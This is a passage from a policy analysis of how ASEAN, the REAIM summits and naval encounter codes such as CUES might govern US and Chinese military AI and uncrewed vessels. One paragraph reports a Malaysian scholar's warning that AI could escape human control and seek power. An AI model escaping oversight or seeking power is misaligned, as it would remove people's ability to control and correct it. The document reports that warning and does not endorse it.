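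In the tenth paragraph, the ministers recognise a need for safeguards, some of which should concern "human judgement and control over the use of force". Whether or not ASEAN's drafters intended it, the phrase includes both the American and the Chinese preferred terms. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American officials have generally resisted the word "control" as too strict for conventional weapons. Chinese officials use "human control".

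The same paragraph ties the safeguards to each country's "respective obligations under applicable international law". The word "respective" matters because those obligations differ. China is a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The United States has not ratified it, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules.

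In the last three introductory paragraphs, the ministers note that their armed forces are already adopting AI, that some are far ahead of others, and that they should share lessons with one another and with outside partners.

### What they promised to do

In the firmest of the four commitments, the ministers promise to promote responsible use of AI and to ensure that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines", consistent with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. A commander whose drone hit a hospital, for example, could not avoid responsibility by saying that the software had chosen the target.

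The ministers' promise of accountability does not require a person to make the decision to fire. A navy could let a ship's defences fire automatically and still keep the promise by accepting responsibility for whatever they hit. Only the paragraph on safeguards deals with control before a weapon fires, and there the ministers recognise a need but do not commit to meeting it.

The other commitments are mostly about building up ASEAN's armed forces and their knowledge of AI. The ministers undertake to narrow the gap between members through training, joint research and "transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". They also plan to develop cooperation through a network of ASEAN cyber-defence units, a cyber-security information centre and the ADMM-Plus working group on cyber security. They encourage all the ADMM-Plus working groups to discuss AI "where appropriate".

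These groups could bring American and Chinese officers into the same discussion of AI, and a group could add AI to its programme without a new ministerial text. But each group has a Plus country as co-chair, and ASEAN's ministers cannot instruct the Plus countries to take up the subject.

The statement is not legally binding. It has no signatures, ratification procedure or provision for settling disputes. ASEAN had ten members at the time, and its ministers adopted the text by consensus, as they do all their joint statements. The wording also requires little of governments, since holding a single seminar could be enough for one to claim that it is acting to "promote", "develop" or "encourage" something.

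### What the statement leaves out

The ministers set up no system for reporting incidents and named no office to receive reports. If an American drone boat and a Chinese one collided near a disputed reef, and both governments had accepted the Penang text, they would have to agree that people, not software, were responsible. But neither would have to tell the other that its boat had been steering itself, hand over the boat's data, or stop using the same software while engineers looked for the fault.

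The two governments might even dispute whether the text applied, because the ministers did not define AI or say which military systems they meant. A government could argue that rule-based software, like that of the Patriot battery in 2003, is not AI. The statement also never mentions autonomous weapons, so it does not specify how much independence a weapon must have to count as one.

The statement also contains nothing on nuclear command beyond the general reference to disarmament. That is understandable, because no ASEAN country has nuclear weapons. But Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima only three months earlier that humans should control the decision to use them, and ASEAN's ministers could have welcomed that agreement without harming their own interests. That would have given it support from a region that both powers court, just as Trump was returning to office.

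The ministers also did not provide for verification. Inspecting software is difficult even between allies, since a navy can change how a drone behaves by updating it after the inspectors leave. The ministers could have asked for something easier, such as an annual statement of each country's policy on human control. China promises openness about its policy on military AI, and the Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, so this would not have been an unreasonable request of either country.

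### Proposals from ASEAN's defence institutes

Six months after Penang, the Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI), a group of defence research institutes from the ASEAN countries, met in Pattaya, Thailand, from 26 to 29 August 2025 to work out what should come next. NADI is formally an unofficial dialogue, but many speakers at its meetings are serving officers, and it sends its reports to the ADMM through senior defence officials. Its *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) lists delegations from nine countries. Cambodia, which had fought a brief border war with Thailand in July, is not among them.

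Several delegates wanted much more than the ministers had adopted. Brigadier General Tarsisius Yoga Pranoto, from the Indonesian armed forces' research centre, proposed a permanent ASEAN working group on AI in defence and a code limiting how armed forces may use the technology. A second Indonesian speaker, Ruby Alamsyah, called for a binding document. Vietnam's delegate, Senior Colonel Vu Cao Dinh, also favoured a code, but suggested that practical cooperation start in less sensitive areas.

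Adam Leong Kok Wey of Malaysia's National Defence University warned that AI might one day escape human control and seek power for itself, a danger that ministers rarely discuss at these meetings. He wanted ASEAN to agree on rules for AI research as well as for military use. He proposed adding AI to the work of the existing cyber-defence network instead of creating another body.

Singapore's delegate, Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman of RSIS, made the most practical proposals. He wanted the ADMM's existing centres to monitor AI risks and send their analysis to the defence ministries. He also suggested that defence officials meet the regional team that responds to cyber attacks and ASEAN's civilian working group on AI, which belongs to the organisation's economic side. In *AI in Defence* (Abdul Rahman, 2025), a commentary published on the last day of the meeting, he urged ASEAN's armed forces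 to think about their next steps before the ministers met again that autumn.

His remaining proposal has the most to offer the United States and China. ASEAN's armed forces would try out AI in non-combat work under the ADMM-Plus working groups, and officials would use the experience to develop confidence-building measures. In a disaster-relief exercise, for instance, American and Chinese officers could both use software to find passable roads after a flood. They could then compare how often it was wrong and when people overruled it, without revealing anything about their weapons. The 1999 American law restricting contact with the PLA makes an exception for humanitarian exercises, so the Pentagon would have more freedom in such an exercise than in a discussion of targeting.

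NADI's final recommendations included a non-binding code of responsible military AI, a centre for sharing intelligence on AI threats, a long-term roadmap and the use of AI in working-group projects. Even among researchers, the most demanding earlier proposals, a permanent working group and a binding code, were missing from the list that all the delegations endorsed.

ASEAN's ministers could have acted on the list when they met in Kuala Lumpur two months later. They adopted papers on search and rescue, undersea infrastructure and cooperation between military history institutions, but no code on AI. Their most relevant decision was to approve guidelines and a roadmap for the cyber-defence network, which the Penang statement had named as a place for work on AI. Two months was probably too short for a new code to pass through ASEAN's committees, but there was still no sign of one a year later.

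The Kuala Lumpur declaration also shows that the ministers most valued the part of the Penang statement about building defence capabilities. It welcomes the statement for promoting cooperation "to enhance collective defence capabilities in AI", but does not repeat the language about human control or accountability. Khaled had put more weight on responsibility the day before, telling reporters that AI "must enhance security, not create new risks". For most ASEAN defence ministries, though, the immediate problem is having too little AI, which limits how hard they will press the much stronger United States and China to restrain theirs.

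### The REAIM summits

Governments outside ASEAN have taken a different approach. Since 2023 they have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each ending with a document that countries can choose whether to endorse.

| Document | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
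| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Penang joint statement, February 2025 | ASEAN defence ministers | Not a member | Not a member |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague summit is overlooked evidence for the value of multilateral meetings. It ended on 16 February 2023, twelve days after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon and China refused a call between the defence ministers. Although military contact was at its worst in years, both governments endorsed the same document on military AI, which a third government had drafted. The document was general and had no legal force, and diplomats had prepared it long before the balloon appeared.

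That agreement did not last. China did not endorse the Seoul document, and by the meeting in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, the United States had lost interest too. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* reports that both countries sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that the proposed text had 20 points, including human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training.

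Singapore is the ASEAN country most closely tied to REAIM, having co-hosted the 2024 summit. Support elsewhere in the bloc is harder to establish. Capacity names seven of the 35 countries that signed in A Coruña, including Britain, South Korea and Ukraine. None of the seven is in ASEAN, but the other 28 are not named. In the Penang statement, ASEAN's ministers cited the UN's work but did not mention REAIM, perhaps because they preferred to cite bodies to which all their countries belong.

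### Why both powers stayed out in 2026

Delegates in A Coruña gave two explanations, according to Capacity. Governments were unsure about future relations between the United States and Europe, and they did not want to give up a military advantage. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the second problem a "prisoner's dilemma". Every country might be safer if all were careful with military AI, but each fears that its rivals will move faster if it is careful alone.

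Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises a longer list of reasons from Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper Beijing Daily. He argued that Washington wants to protect its lead and prefers to write rules with its allies. China, he said, doubted vague terms such as "responsible use", suspected the text would lock in Western dominance and wanted room to develop its own systems. He added that neither country could check whether the other was complying, and that the text was too general to address specific dangers such as autonomous weapons.

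These objections conflict, because a text too vague to deal with autonomous weapons would hardly restrict how China develops them. Jin's comments are better evidence of Chinese suspicions than of American motives, and he was not speaking for either government. His point about who writes the rules is the most persuasive, because it fits China's position in Geneva in 2024, when its officials argued that the United Nations should be the main forum.

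The head of the Chinese delegation in A Coruña, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department, made the same case. According to the ministry, he said that countries should follow international humanitarian law and ensure that weapon systems "always remain under human control". He called for a larger UN role, rules that vary with the type of system, and an end to what he described as an obsession with absolute military advantage. He said China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces but would not enter an arms race and would be open about its policy.

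Little of this conflicts with the Penang statement or with the document China declined to sign, which also called for human oversight. Li spoke of using military AI in peacekeeping and humanitarian work, and the ADMM-Plus already has working groups in both areas. Beijing would also find it harder to dismiss a statement from ASEAN as a Western project.

Horowitz, who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon under Biden, and Kahn draw a different lesson from A Coruña. They argue that middle powers should continue the process whether or not the United States and China join in, because most armed forces want practical help in using AI safely. This would be useful to ASEAN's defence ministries, which asked for much the same help at Penang, but it would not make an encounter between American and Chinese drones any safer.

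### Is the text too thin to matter?

At the NADI meeting, Siti Nurnabilah Haji Abd Rahman, a researcher at Brunei's defence ministry, said that the Penang statement lacked comprehensive safeguards and that the gaps increased the risk of misperception and miscalculation. She proposed a code of practice with common standards for managing incidents. Other participants complained that ASEAN's existing work on AI was mostly civilian.

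She also credited the statement with requiring transparency and "human-in-the-loop" oversight, which usually means that a person must approve each use of force. The statement contains neither term. If a specialist from a member country can read "human judgement and control" as a strict rule, a navy that wants more automation could just as easily read it loosely. Two governments might not discover that they understood the phrase differently until one of their drones had fired.

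The argument for thin wording is that rivals can agree to it. In Geneva in 2019, the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons, including the United States and China, adopted by consensus the principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The Penang sentence on accountability closely follows that principle. Both powers had therefore accepted the substance of ASEAN's firmest commitment more than five years before ASEAN's ministers adopted it, and they endorsed common wording again in The Hague.

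This argument has limits, because the United States and China both refused *Pathways to Action* at A Coruña even though it was also voluntary. Weaker wording removes some reasons to reject a text, but it does not help when a government objects to the sponsors or sees no benefit in signing. An ADMM-Plus text would also be harder to adopt because it would require consensus, whereas thirty-five countries could publish *Pathways to Action* without Washington and Beijing.

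The wider meeting could not adopt the Penang statement unchanged. American officials would probably strike out the promise of technology transfer, even "on mutually agreed terms", because China could cite it against US controls on advanced chips. They might also resist the references to UN texts. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China would want to keep those references, and might ask for language against seeking military superiority, which the Pentagon would not accept.

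The list of risks, the sentence on accountability and the phrase about human judgement and control would have a better chance of being adopted. Together they would fill less than half a page. They would require less of the two militaries than the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, but both governments would have adopted them in writing. If China sent its defence minister, the two ministers would have done so in person.

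Those few lines would be more useful if the ministers attached a task to them. They could ask officials from all nineteen countries to explain, before the next meeting, what each country means by human judgement and control, using one example such as a patrol drone that meets a crewed ship. The answers would help even if they differed. An American officer who learned that a Chinese drone could fire unless someone stopped it would know to keep farther away, as would a Chinese officer who learned the same about an American drone.

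## Rules for encounters between ships and aircraft as a precedent

The United States and China have accepted common safety rules before, and a regional meeting produced the best known of them. On 22 April 2014, in the Chinese port of Qingdao, naval leaders from 21 countries adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a voluntary set of signals and manoeuvres for warships and naval aircraft that meet by chance. They adopted it at the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a meeting the region's navies hold every two years that is not an ASEAN body. ASEAN's defence ministers later took up CUES, and in 2018 they adopted guidelines for military aircraft. By then American and Chinese officers had also negotiated rules directly with each other, so only some of the rules the two countries shared came from regional forums.

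### How China came to accept the naval code

*Managing unplanned encounters at sea* (Le Mière, 2014) says the symposium had discussed a code since 2000. Writers disagree about who first proposed it. *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (Zhou, 2014) credits New Zealand, while the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, an Indian research group, credits Australia. Neither account credits the United States or China. At the 2012 symposium, China was the only country to reject the draft. The Indian group reports that China objected because the code was meant to be legally binding.

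The version adopted in Qingdao addresses that objection. The English text, which a Japanese translator reproduced in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (Western Pacific Naval Symposium, 2014), says that the code is not legally binding, that each navy may choose whether to adopt it, and that it is not an international agreement or treaty. China also probably did not want to vote down a safety code at a meeting it was hosting. Zhou, writing from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, suggested that naval officers celebrate the code's adoption.

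The regional setting of CUES removed another obstacle to China's acceptance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, after years of their ships deliberately bumping one another. Zhou notes that many of its articles resemble those of CUES, and quotes a US navy secretary as saying in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s. According to a news report carried by U.S. Pacific Command, China nevertheless resisted a similar agreement with the United States for years because it implied that the two countries were adversaries, as Washington and Moscow had been. CUES had no such implication, since countries such as Canada and Tonga also adopted it. Beijing might likewise find a rule on military drones easier to accept as one government among many.

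The symposium also brought together people who could put the code into practice. The head of the US Navy and the commander of its Pacific Fleet attended, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Navy Leaders Agree to Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (2014). Admiral Wu Shengli, the head of China's navy, also attended and, unlike a Chinese defence minister, had command of ships.

### What the code asks of a captain

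CUES combines standard phrases with guidance on courteous conduct. A captain who meets a foreign warship calls it on a standard radio channel, in English, and gives the ship's name, hull number or call sign, and its nationality. A captain who does not know whom to call uses the address "unknown station". The two crews can then use short standard signals to tell each other what they are doing. Some signals come in two stages, a warning and then an order to execute, so that the other crew has time to decode them. Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* adds that crews fire green, yellow and red flares in different situations.

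Captains should also keep a safe distance. The code gives no figure but lists seven things to consider, including visibility, traffic, how easily both ships can turn, the training of the crew and the other ship's intentions. It says a prudent commander "might generally avoid" aiming guns, missiles, torpedo tubes or fire-control radar at the other ship, shining lights onto its bridge, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, and staging mock attacks. The code also lets captains decide whether to share their positions.

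The code applies to warships, submarines, naval support ships and naval aircraft, but not to coast guards. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations*, an academic article, points out that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement vessels. The code also defines an "unplanned encounter" as one in which ships meet "casually or unexpectedly", which excludes cases such as a Chinese frigate that has followed an American destroyer for two days.

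It is less clear whether CUES applies in territorial waters, within twelve nautical miles of a coast. Le Mière describes it as a code for ships that meet outside these waters, but the text sets no such limit, and the academic article calls its geographical scope unclear. This matters around disputed reefs, where one captain may believe the ship is on the open sea while the other thinks it has entered Chinese waters. After the USS Lassen sailed past one of China's artificial islands in October 2015, MarineLink reported that the two countries at times interpreted their safety protocols differently. The symposium does not settle such disputes, because the code leaves them to the governments concerned.

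### How the code spread

In 2015 the crews of the American warship Fort Worth and a Chinese warship used CUES when they met in the South China Sea. Admiral Michelle Howard, then the US Navy's second-ranking officer, called it a success, according to U.S. Pacific Command. CUES has no legal force, but a U.S. Department of Defense instruction requires American military aircraft to observe reasonable warning procedures and cites the code as an example.

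ASEAN's meetings helped to widen the use of the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). In September 2016 the leaders of ASEAN and China issued a joint statement applying CUES in the South China Sea. A year later all eighteen governments then in the ADMM-Plus adopted it, according to NDTV. That brought in India, Myanmar and landlocked Laos, none of which was among the 21 members of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium. The ministers did not need to negotiate the code's content, because the navies had already done so. American and Chinese warships both took part in an ADMM-Plus maritime exercise between Busan and Singapore in 2019, and exercises like this let crews practise the signals together.

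### The bilateral memoranda of 2014 and 2015

The two militaries were working on their own rules at the same time. Xi had suggested new confidence-building measures to President Barack Obama in June 2013, but the talks became urgent only after a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol aircraft in August 2014, four months after Qingdao. According to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, officers then held five week-long meetings over eight weeks. The two defence ministers signed two memoranda that November, one on notice of major military activities and the other on rules of behaviour for encounters.

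The preamble to the second, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014), recognises that both navies had contributed to CUES, so the negotiators could start from a text that each side had already accepted. They covered ships first. A supplement to the memorandum (U.S. Department of Defense, 2015), which officials signed in Beijing and Washington in September 2015, added an annex on encounters in the air.

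The annex was weaker than its title suggests. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) reported that pilots were to follow international rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". CIMSEC's *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* objects that the annex encourages pilots to talk to each other but specifies that they are not obliged to. The annex also lets each country judge safe separation by its own national rules. International law already required military pilots to fly with due regard for other aircraft, so CIMSEC considers a sentence about what they "should" do a step backwards. Glaser's *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters* (2015) was more positive about the accord, which few other observers had noticed.

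Officials finished this annex in the same autumn that the ADMM-Plus failed to issue a joint declaration because of disagreement over the South China Sea. SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) recommends leaving disputes over boundaries and law to senior leaders while officers deal with other risks in the meantime. The same approach could help with rules for drones, provided the negotiators do not try to settle whose waters the drones are in.

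### ASEAN's guidelines for military aircraft

ASEAN's ministers adopted the *2018 Guidelines for Air Military Encounters* (ASEAN, 2018) in Singapore on 19 October 2018. The text has no named author. Singapore chaired the meeting and had campaigned for rules on air encounters, so its officials probably led the drafting. The draft then went through the ADMM's working group and senior officials' meetings, which do not include the Plus countries.

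ASEAN's drafters apparently took some of the language in their guidelines from the US–China annex of 2015. Both texts contain the same sentence calling for aircrew to refrain from "uncivil language" and unfriendly gestures, and under both, each side should consult its own national rules when it decides how close is too close. Because Washington and Beijing had already agreed to this language, the guidelines were easy for both to support but contained little that was new for either.

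Under the guidelines, pilots should identify themselves, communicate actively and keep a safe separation, though the guidelines again set no minimum distance. Pilots should avoid approaching another aircraft at an uncontrolled speed, blocking its manoeuvres, performing aerobatics near it, firing flares or weapons towards it, using harmful lasers, or interfering with take-offs and landings.

The main text of the guidelines covers only "unintentional encounters" over the "high seas". Most dangerous incidents, however, begin when a fighter deliberately intercepts another aircraft. An annex asks pilots to behave professionally during deliberate approaches, but it does not explain how that fits with the narrower scope of the main text. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, "high seas" generally refers to water outside any country's exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical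 miles from the coast. The United States treats almost everything beyond twelve miles as open to military flights. An American and a Chinese pilot could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the guidelines applied over much of the South China Sea.

The Plus countries gave their support the next day, when Mattis, Wei and the other ministers broadly endorsed the guidelines "in principle", according to Bloomberg's *U.S., China Agree to Asia Defense Rules to Avoid Air Crashes*. This was a useful gesture three weeks after the near-collision involving the USS Decatur, but they did not adopt the guidelines, and each government could still decide what to tell its own pilots. Non-ASEAN air forces may use the guidelines but do not help run them. Only ASEAN ministers can revise the text, by consensus, so the United States and China would have no vote on an amendment about autonomous aircraft.

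### Have the rules changed behaviour?

By the American account, Chinese pilots began to ignore the air rules on a large scale six years after the rules were introduced. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, said in October 2023 that there had been more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft since autumn 2021, more than in the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied and partner aircraft, the total was nearly 300, according to a news report on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, an American air force unit. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Releases Declassified Images, Videos of Coercive and Risky PLA* (2023) illustrated 15 of the cases.

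A week later, a Chinese fighter approached an American B-52 bomber at night over the South China Sea and, by the US account, came within ten feet of it. Pacific Air Forces' *Unprofessional Intercept of US B-52 over South China Sea* described the intercept as contrary to international air safety rules.

China's defence ministry replied that American forces were the root cause because they had come so far to spy on China. It counted more than 2,000 close-in flights by US reconnaissance aircraft in 2023, according to Global Times. China Daily reported that a ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, added that China could hardly intercept American aircraft and ships if they did not come. This argument is about whether the aircraft should be there at all, which neither the 2015 annex nor the ASEAN guidelines settles.

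The two figures measure different things, but even if every intercept on the Pentagon's list had happened in 2023, at least nine in ten of the flights China counted that year would have passed without one. The list also leaves out ships, so it is little help in judging how well CUES has worked at sea.

Video of an encounter does not settle who was at fault. On 26 October 2023 China released video of the destroyer USS Ralph Johnson, which it accused of turning sharply and crossing the bow of a Chinese destroyer that August. The ships came within 670 metres of each other, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). The Washington Times (2023) reported that the US Pacific Fleet said the encounters had been safe and legal. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) sets no minimum distance, so coming within 670 metres is not in itself a violation.

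American officials described the intercepts as a "centralized and concerted campaign" to make US forces change their operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Lives Are at Risk'*. If they were right, better wording in the rules would have made little difference. Safety rules help crews who want to avoid a collision, but they cannot stop a government that finds the risk of collision useful. American commanders reported fewer dangerous intercepts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The rules had not changed, so the presidents' decision to improve relations is a more likely cause.

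The rules still give officers a specific, agreed text to discuss at meetings such as the November 2026 maritime talks in Shanghai, where they would otherwise have only their rival accounts of each incident.

Encounters between U.S. and Chinese forces are likely to become more common. The U.S. Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) expects them to operate increasingly close to each other as the PLA expands its reach. According to CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, the two carriers China then had in service spent nearly twice as many days beyond the first island chain in 2025 as in 2024. More of the ships and aircraft that meet there will also be uncrewed.

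### An uncrewed American vessel meets a Chinese frigate

A large, uncrewed American surface vessel crossing the South China Sea could encounter a Chinese frigate ahead. The vessel would carry sensors but no weapons, and software would steer it while an officer in San Diego followed its progress by satellite. This is plausible because the US Navy sent four prototypes of such vessels across the Pacific in 2023.

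The frigate's captain might first wonder whether CUES applies. The code expressly counts uncrewed aircraft as naval aircraft, but its definition of a naval ship does not mention uncrewed vessels. Under the law of the sea, a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, and this vessel has no crew. It could still qualify as a "naval auxiliary", which CUES defines as a vessel, other than a warship, that the armed forces own or control and use for government service. American lawyers would probably argue that it qualifies. A Chinese captain might disagree, and in 2016 a Chinese crew picked up an American underwater glider.

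If the captain does follow CUES, the encounter would go roughly like this.

| CUES step | What the vessel could do by itself | Where the code assumes a person on watch |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe speed and distance | Measure the range by radar and turn away | Each captain considers the crew's training and the other ship's intentions |
| Call by radio, in English | Broadcast its name and nationality | Someone understands the reply and answers questions |
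| Share position and plans | Transmit its course and speed | The commanding officer decides whether to share them |
| Exchange signals by voice, flag or light | Show standard lights and send set phrases | The crew decodes each signal and waits for the order to execute |
| Avoid acts that look hostile | Keep lights and lasers off | A "prudent commander" considers how an act might look from the other ship |
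| Announce a breakdown | Sound the horn and switch on red lights | By day, someone hoists two black balls |
| Deal with radio interference | Detect that it has lost a signal | Someone finds the source and asks the other ship to stop |

Crews train for these steps as teams. According to U.S. Pacific Command, when the American command ship Blue Ridge practised the code with a Japanese ship, the officer of the deck described using signals, flags and radios. The officer in San Diego could do some of this work. If the frigate called by radio, the vessel could relay the call by satellite and the officer could answer, perhaps after a short delay. The Chinese captain might not realise that the voice came from California.

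A lost satellite link would be more dangerous. The Chinese frigate calls the uncrewed American vessel three times and gets no reply. Its captain might conclude that the Americans are being rude, that the vessel has a fault, or that its mission requires silence. The vessel shows no distress lights, and its engines and rudder work, so it has not suffered either of the breakdowns that CUES gives as examples. It then turns towards the frigate to avoid a fishing boat that the frigate's crew has not noticed. If the frigate's own electronic equipment is interfering with the link, there is nobody on the American vessel to ask the crew to switch it off.

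A protocol of about half a page could cover most of this. It would count uncrewed vessels as naval ships, which would also make it harder to justify picking one up. Each vessel would broadcast that it had no crew and whether a person or software was steering. It would also give a radio channel on which a human supervisor would answer within a fixed time. If it lost contact with that supervisor, it would display an agreed signal, slow down and turn away from crewed ships whenever it safely could. The protocol would also set a minimum distance in nautical miles. CUES already specifies that unit but never uses it to set a limit.

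None of these rules would require either navy to explain how its software recognises a ship. Drafters could start from the European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022), which includes a code of conduct and a policy on how uncrewed vessels should detect and avoid others. China is also developing uncrewed ships, so its navy would benefit from clear rules too. The symposium accepts suggested amendments to CUES "from any competent source", so a country such as Singapore or New Zealand could make the proposal instead of the United States. The ADMM-Plus could then endorse the result, as it did with CUES.

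The fixed response time would probably be the hardest point to agree on. If a navy promised to answer within two minutes, any failure to do so would be an admission that it had lost control of a vessel, and an opponent could use that admission to time an attack or a seizure. The drafters could reduce the danger by applying the rule only in peacetime, but the two governments might disagree about when peacetime had ended.

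### AI that the other side cannot see

CUES covers conduct that both crews can observe. If a frigate crosses a destroyer's bow, sailors on both ships see it, radar records the distance, and either government can publish a video. An AI system that advises a commander on shore leaves no such evidence. Suppose an American headquarters moves two destroyers towards Taiwan after its software misreads a Chinese exercise. The PLA can see the destroyers, but it cannot tell what the software advised, whether an officer questioned the advice, or whether software was involved.

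The naval precedent is therefore much stronger for drones than for AI in command systems. The governments can write rules about distance, signals and what a drone does when it loses contact, and then watch whether it follows them. But if a government promised that a person would review every AI warning before forces move, it could break that promise for years without the other finding out. Even an honest government might not know how carefully its officers were checking the software's advice when they were tired.

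Being able to see an incident does not guarantee agreement about it, since both governments could study the Ralph Johnson video and still disagree. CUES is also useful apart from catching violations, because it gives two crews the same words when both want to avoid an accident. The militaries could do something similar for failures they cannot see by agreeing on a few standard messages, such as "our last movement followed a false alarm" or "we have switched this system off". The Pentagon and the PLA already have a group on the translation of defence terms whose members could work on the wording. It first met in June 2024, according to the U.S. Department of War's 2025 report.

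Such a message would be hard to believe. A captain who hears that another ship is turning to port can check the radar a minute later, but a PLA officer told that two destroyers sailed because of a software error would have only the Americans' word for it and might suspect a trick to buy time. The message would be far more convincing if the destroyers had already turned around.

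## The East Asia Summit and the ASEAN Regional Forum

The ASEAN Regional Forum, which foreign ministers lead, already keeps a directory of officials to contact after a cyber incident. Governments could create a similar one for military AI, so that a military that wants to admit a software error knows whom to tell. The East Asia Summit has more formal authority, since national leaders can order their armed forces to accept limits that defence ministers can only discuss. But neither President Trump nor China's premier was in Manila when the summit met there in November 2026, because the premier had already gone home and Trump had not yet arrived.

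### From a draft to a leaders' statement

The leaders meet for a few hours once a year, which leaves no time for drafting. A government that wants a statement usually finds co-sponsors inside and outside ASEAN and circulates a text months ahead. China, Russia, Vietnam, Indonesia and Thailand, for example, led work on a 2020 statement about epidemics. The participating countries' ambassadors in Jakarta, where ASEAN has its secretariat, then negotiate the wording. In the chairman's statement from Kuala Lumpur, the East Asia Summit (2025) thanked them for their work on that year's two texts. Senior officials and foreign ministers take up whatever the ambassadors cannot settle, and any single government can stop a draft at any stage.

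On 15 November 2018, in Singapore, East Asia Summit leaders adopted a statement on the security of information and communications technologies and of the digital economy. The United States and China were then in a tariff war, which three days later kept the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group from agreeing on a closing declaration, for the first time in that group's history. Agreement on the cyber statement was probably still possible because it covered a narrower subject, had no legal force and followed a similar statement from 2015.

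The effect of the 2018 statement is less clear. Seven years later, in Kuala Lumpur, the leaders were still calling for its implementation and relying on existing ASEAN bodies to carry it out. The chairman's statement gives no example of a cyber attack that the 2018 text had helped anyone handle. A statement on military AI could be adopted in the same way and have as little effect.

### The declaration that failed in 2024

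At the East Asia Summit in Vientiane on 11 October 2024, leaders could not agree on a joint declaration. An American official told Reuters that ASEAN had given its partners a final draft the night before, essentially as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The official said the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and India could all accept it, but China and Russia refused, mainly over a reference to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that went further than the previous year's wording.

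Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, blamed the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, saying they had persistently tried to turn the declaration into a purely political statement. The two accounts are compatible, because Washington can regard a sentence as a plain statement of law while Beijing sees it as criticism of its maritime claims.

Malaysia took fewer risks as chair in 2025. Its chairman's statement covers the South China Sea, Ukraine, Gaza, Korea and Myanmar in a single sentence recording only that the leaders "exchanged views". The leaders also adopted a statement on disaster preparedness and an anniversary declaration, which Free Press Journal's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration Adopted At 20th East Asia Summit* (2025) summarised as a commitment to dialogue, multilateralism and international law. Malaysia also issued an East Asia Summit (2025) text on inclusivity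 and sustainability. It begins "We, the participating countries", as a joint statement would, but is titled a chairman's statement, possibly because some government withheld its agreement.

The Manila declaration of 2026 singled out the law of the sea convention, the subject that had blocked agreement on the 2024 text, even though the American and Chinese delegations were more junior than in Vientiane. The wording had changed, or relations between the two powers had, or both. An AI statement would likewise depend less on who attended the summit than on what Washington and Beijing told their ambassadors in Jakarta in the preceding months.

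### What the summits said about AI

Two of the 59 paragraphs in the Kuala Lumpur chairman's statement mention AI, and neither concerns armed forces. One lists AI among emerging energy technologies, beside carbon capture and smart grids. In the other, on the digital economy, the leaders supported "AI development, innovation and growth, as well as AI safety and governance".

In July 2026, the foreign ministers preparing for the Manila summit discussed criminals' use of AI in online scams and called for closer collaboration on emerging technologies, listing AI first among them, according to ASEAN's *Chair's Statement of the 16th East Asia Summit (EAS) Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). Their language on safety and governance was weaker than the leaders' had been, since they only noted the importance of both. A drafter may simply have rearranged the sentence, but the Trump administration's dislike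 of international AI rules could also explain the change.

The ministers' passage on the South China Sea is more useful for military AI, although it does not mention the technology. They welcomed practical measures to reduce the risk of "accidents, misunderstandings and miscalculation". One such measure would be an agreed signal for a drone boat that has lost contact with its supervisor.

AI was not prominent when the leaders met on 17 November. President Marcos's opening remarks listed areas for cooperation, from maritime affairs and energy to health and education, but did not include AI (Oliquino, 2026, *Marcos urges East Asian unity amid geopolitical tensions*). Two days earlier, he had told ASEAN's leaders that the bloc was making progress on its shared AI goals, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ASEAN liderleri, bölgesel işbirliği ve güvenlik gündemiyle bir araya geldi*. The East Asia Summit's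 other text from Manila dealt with online fraud.

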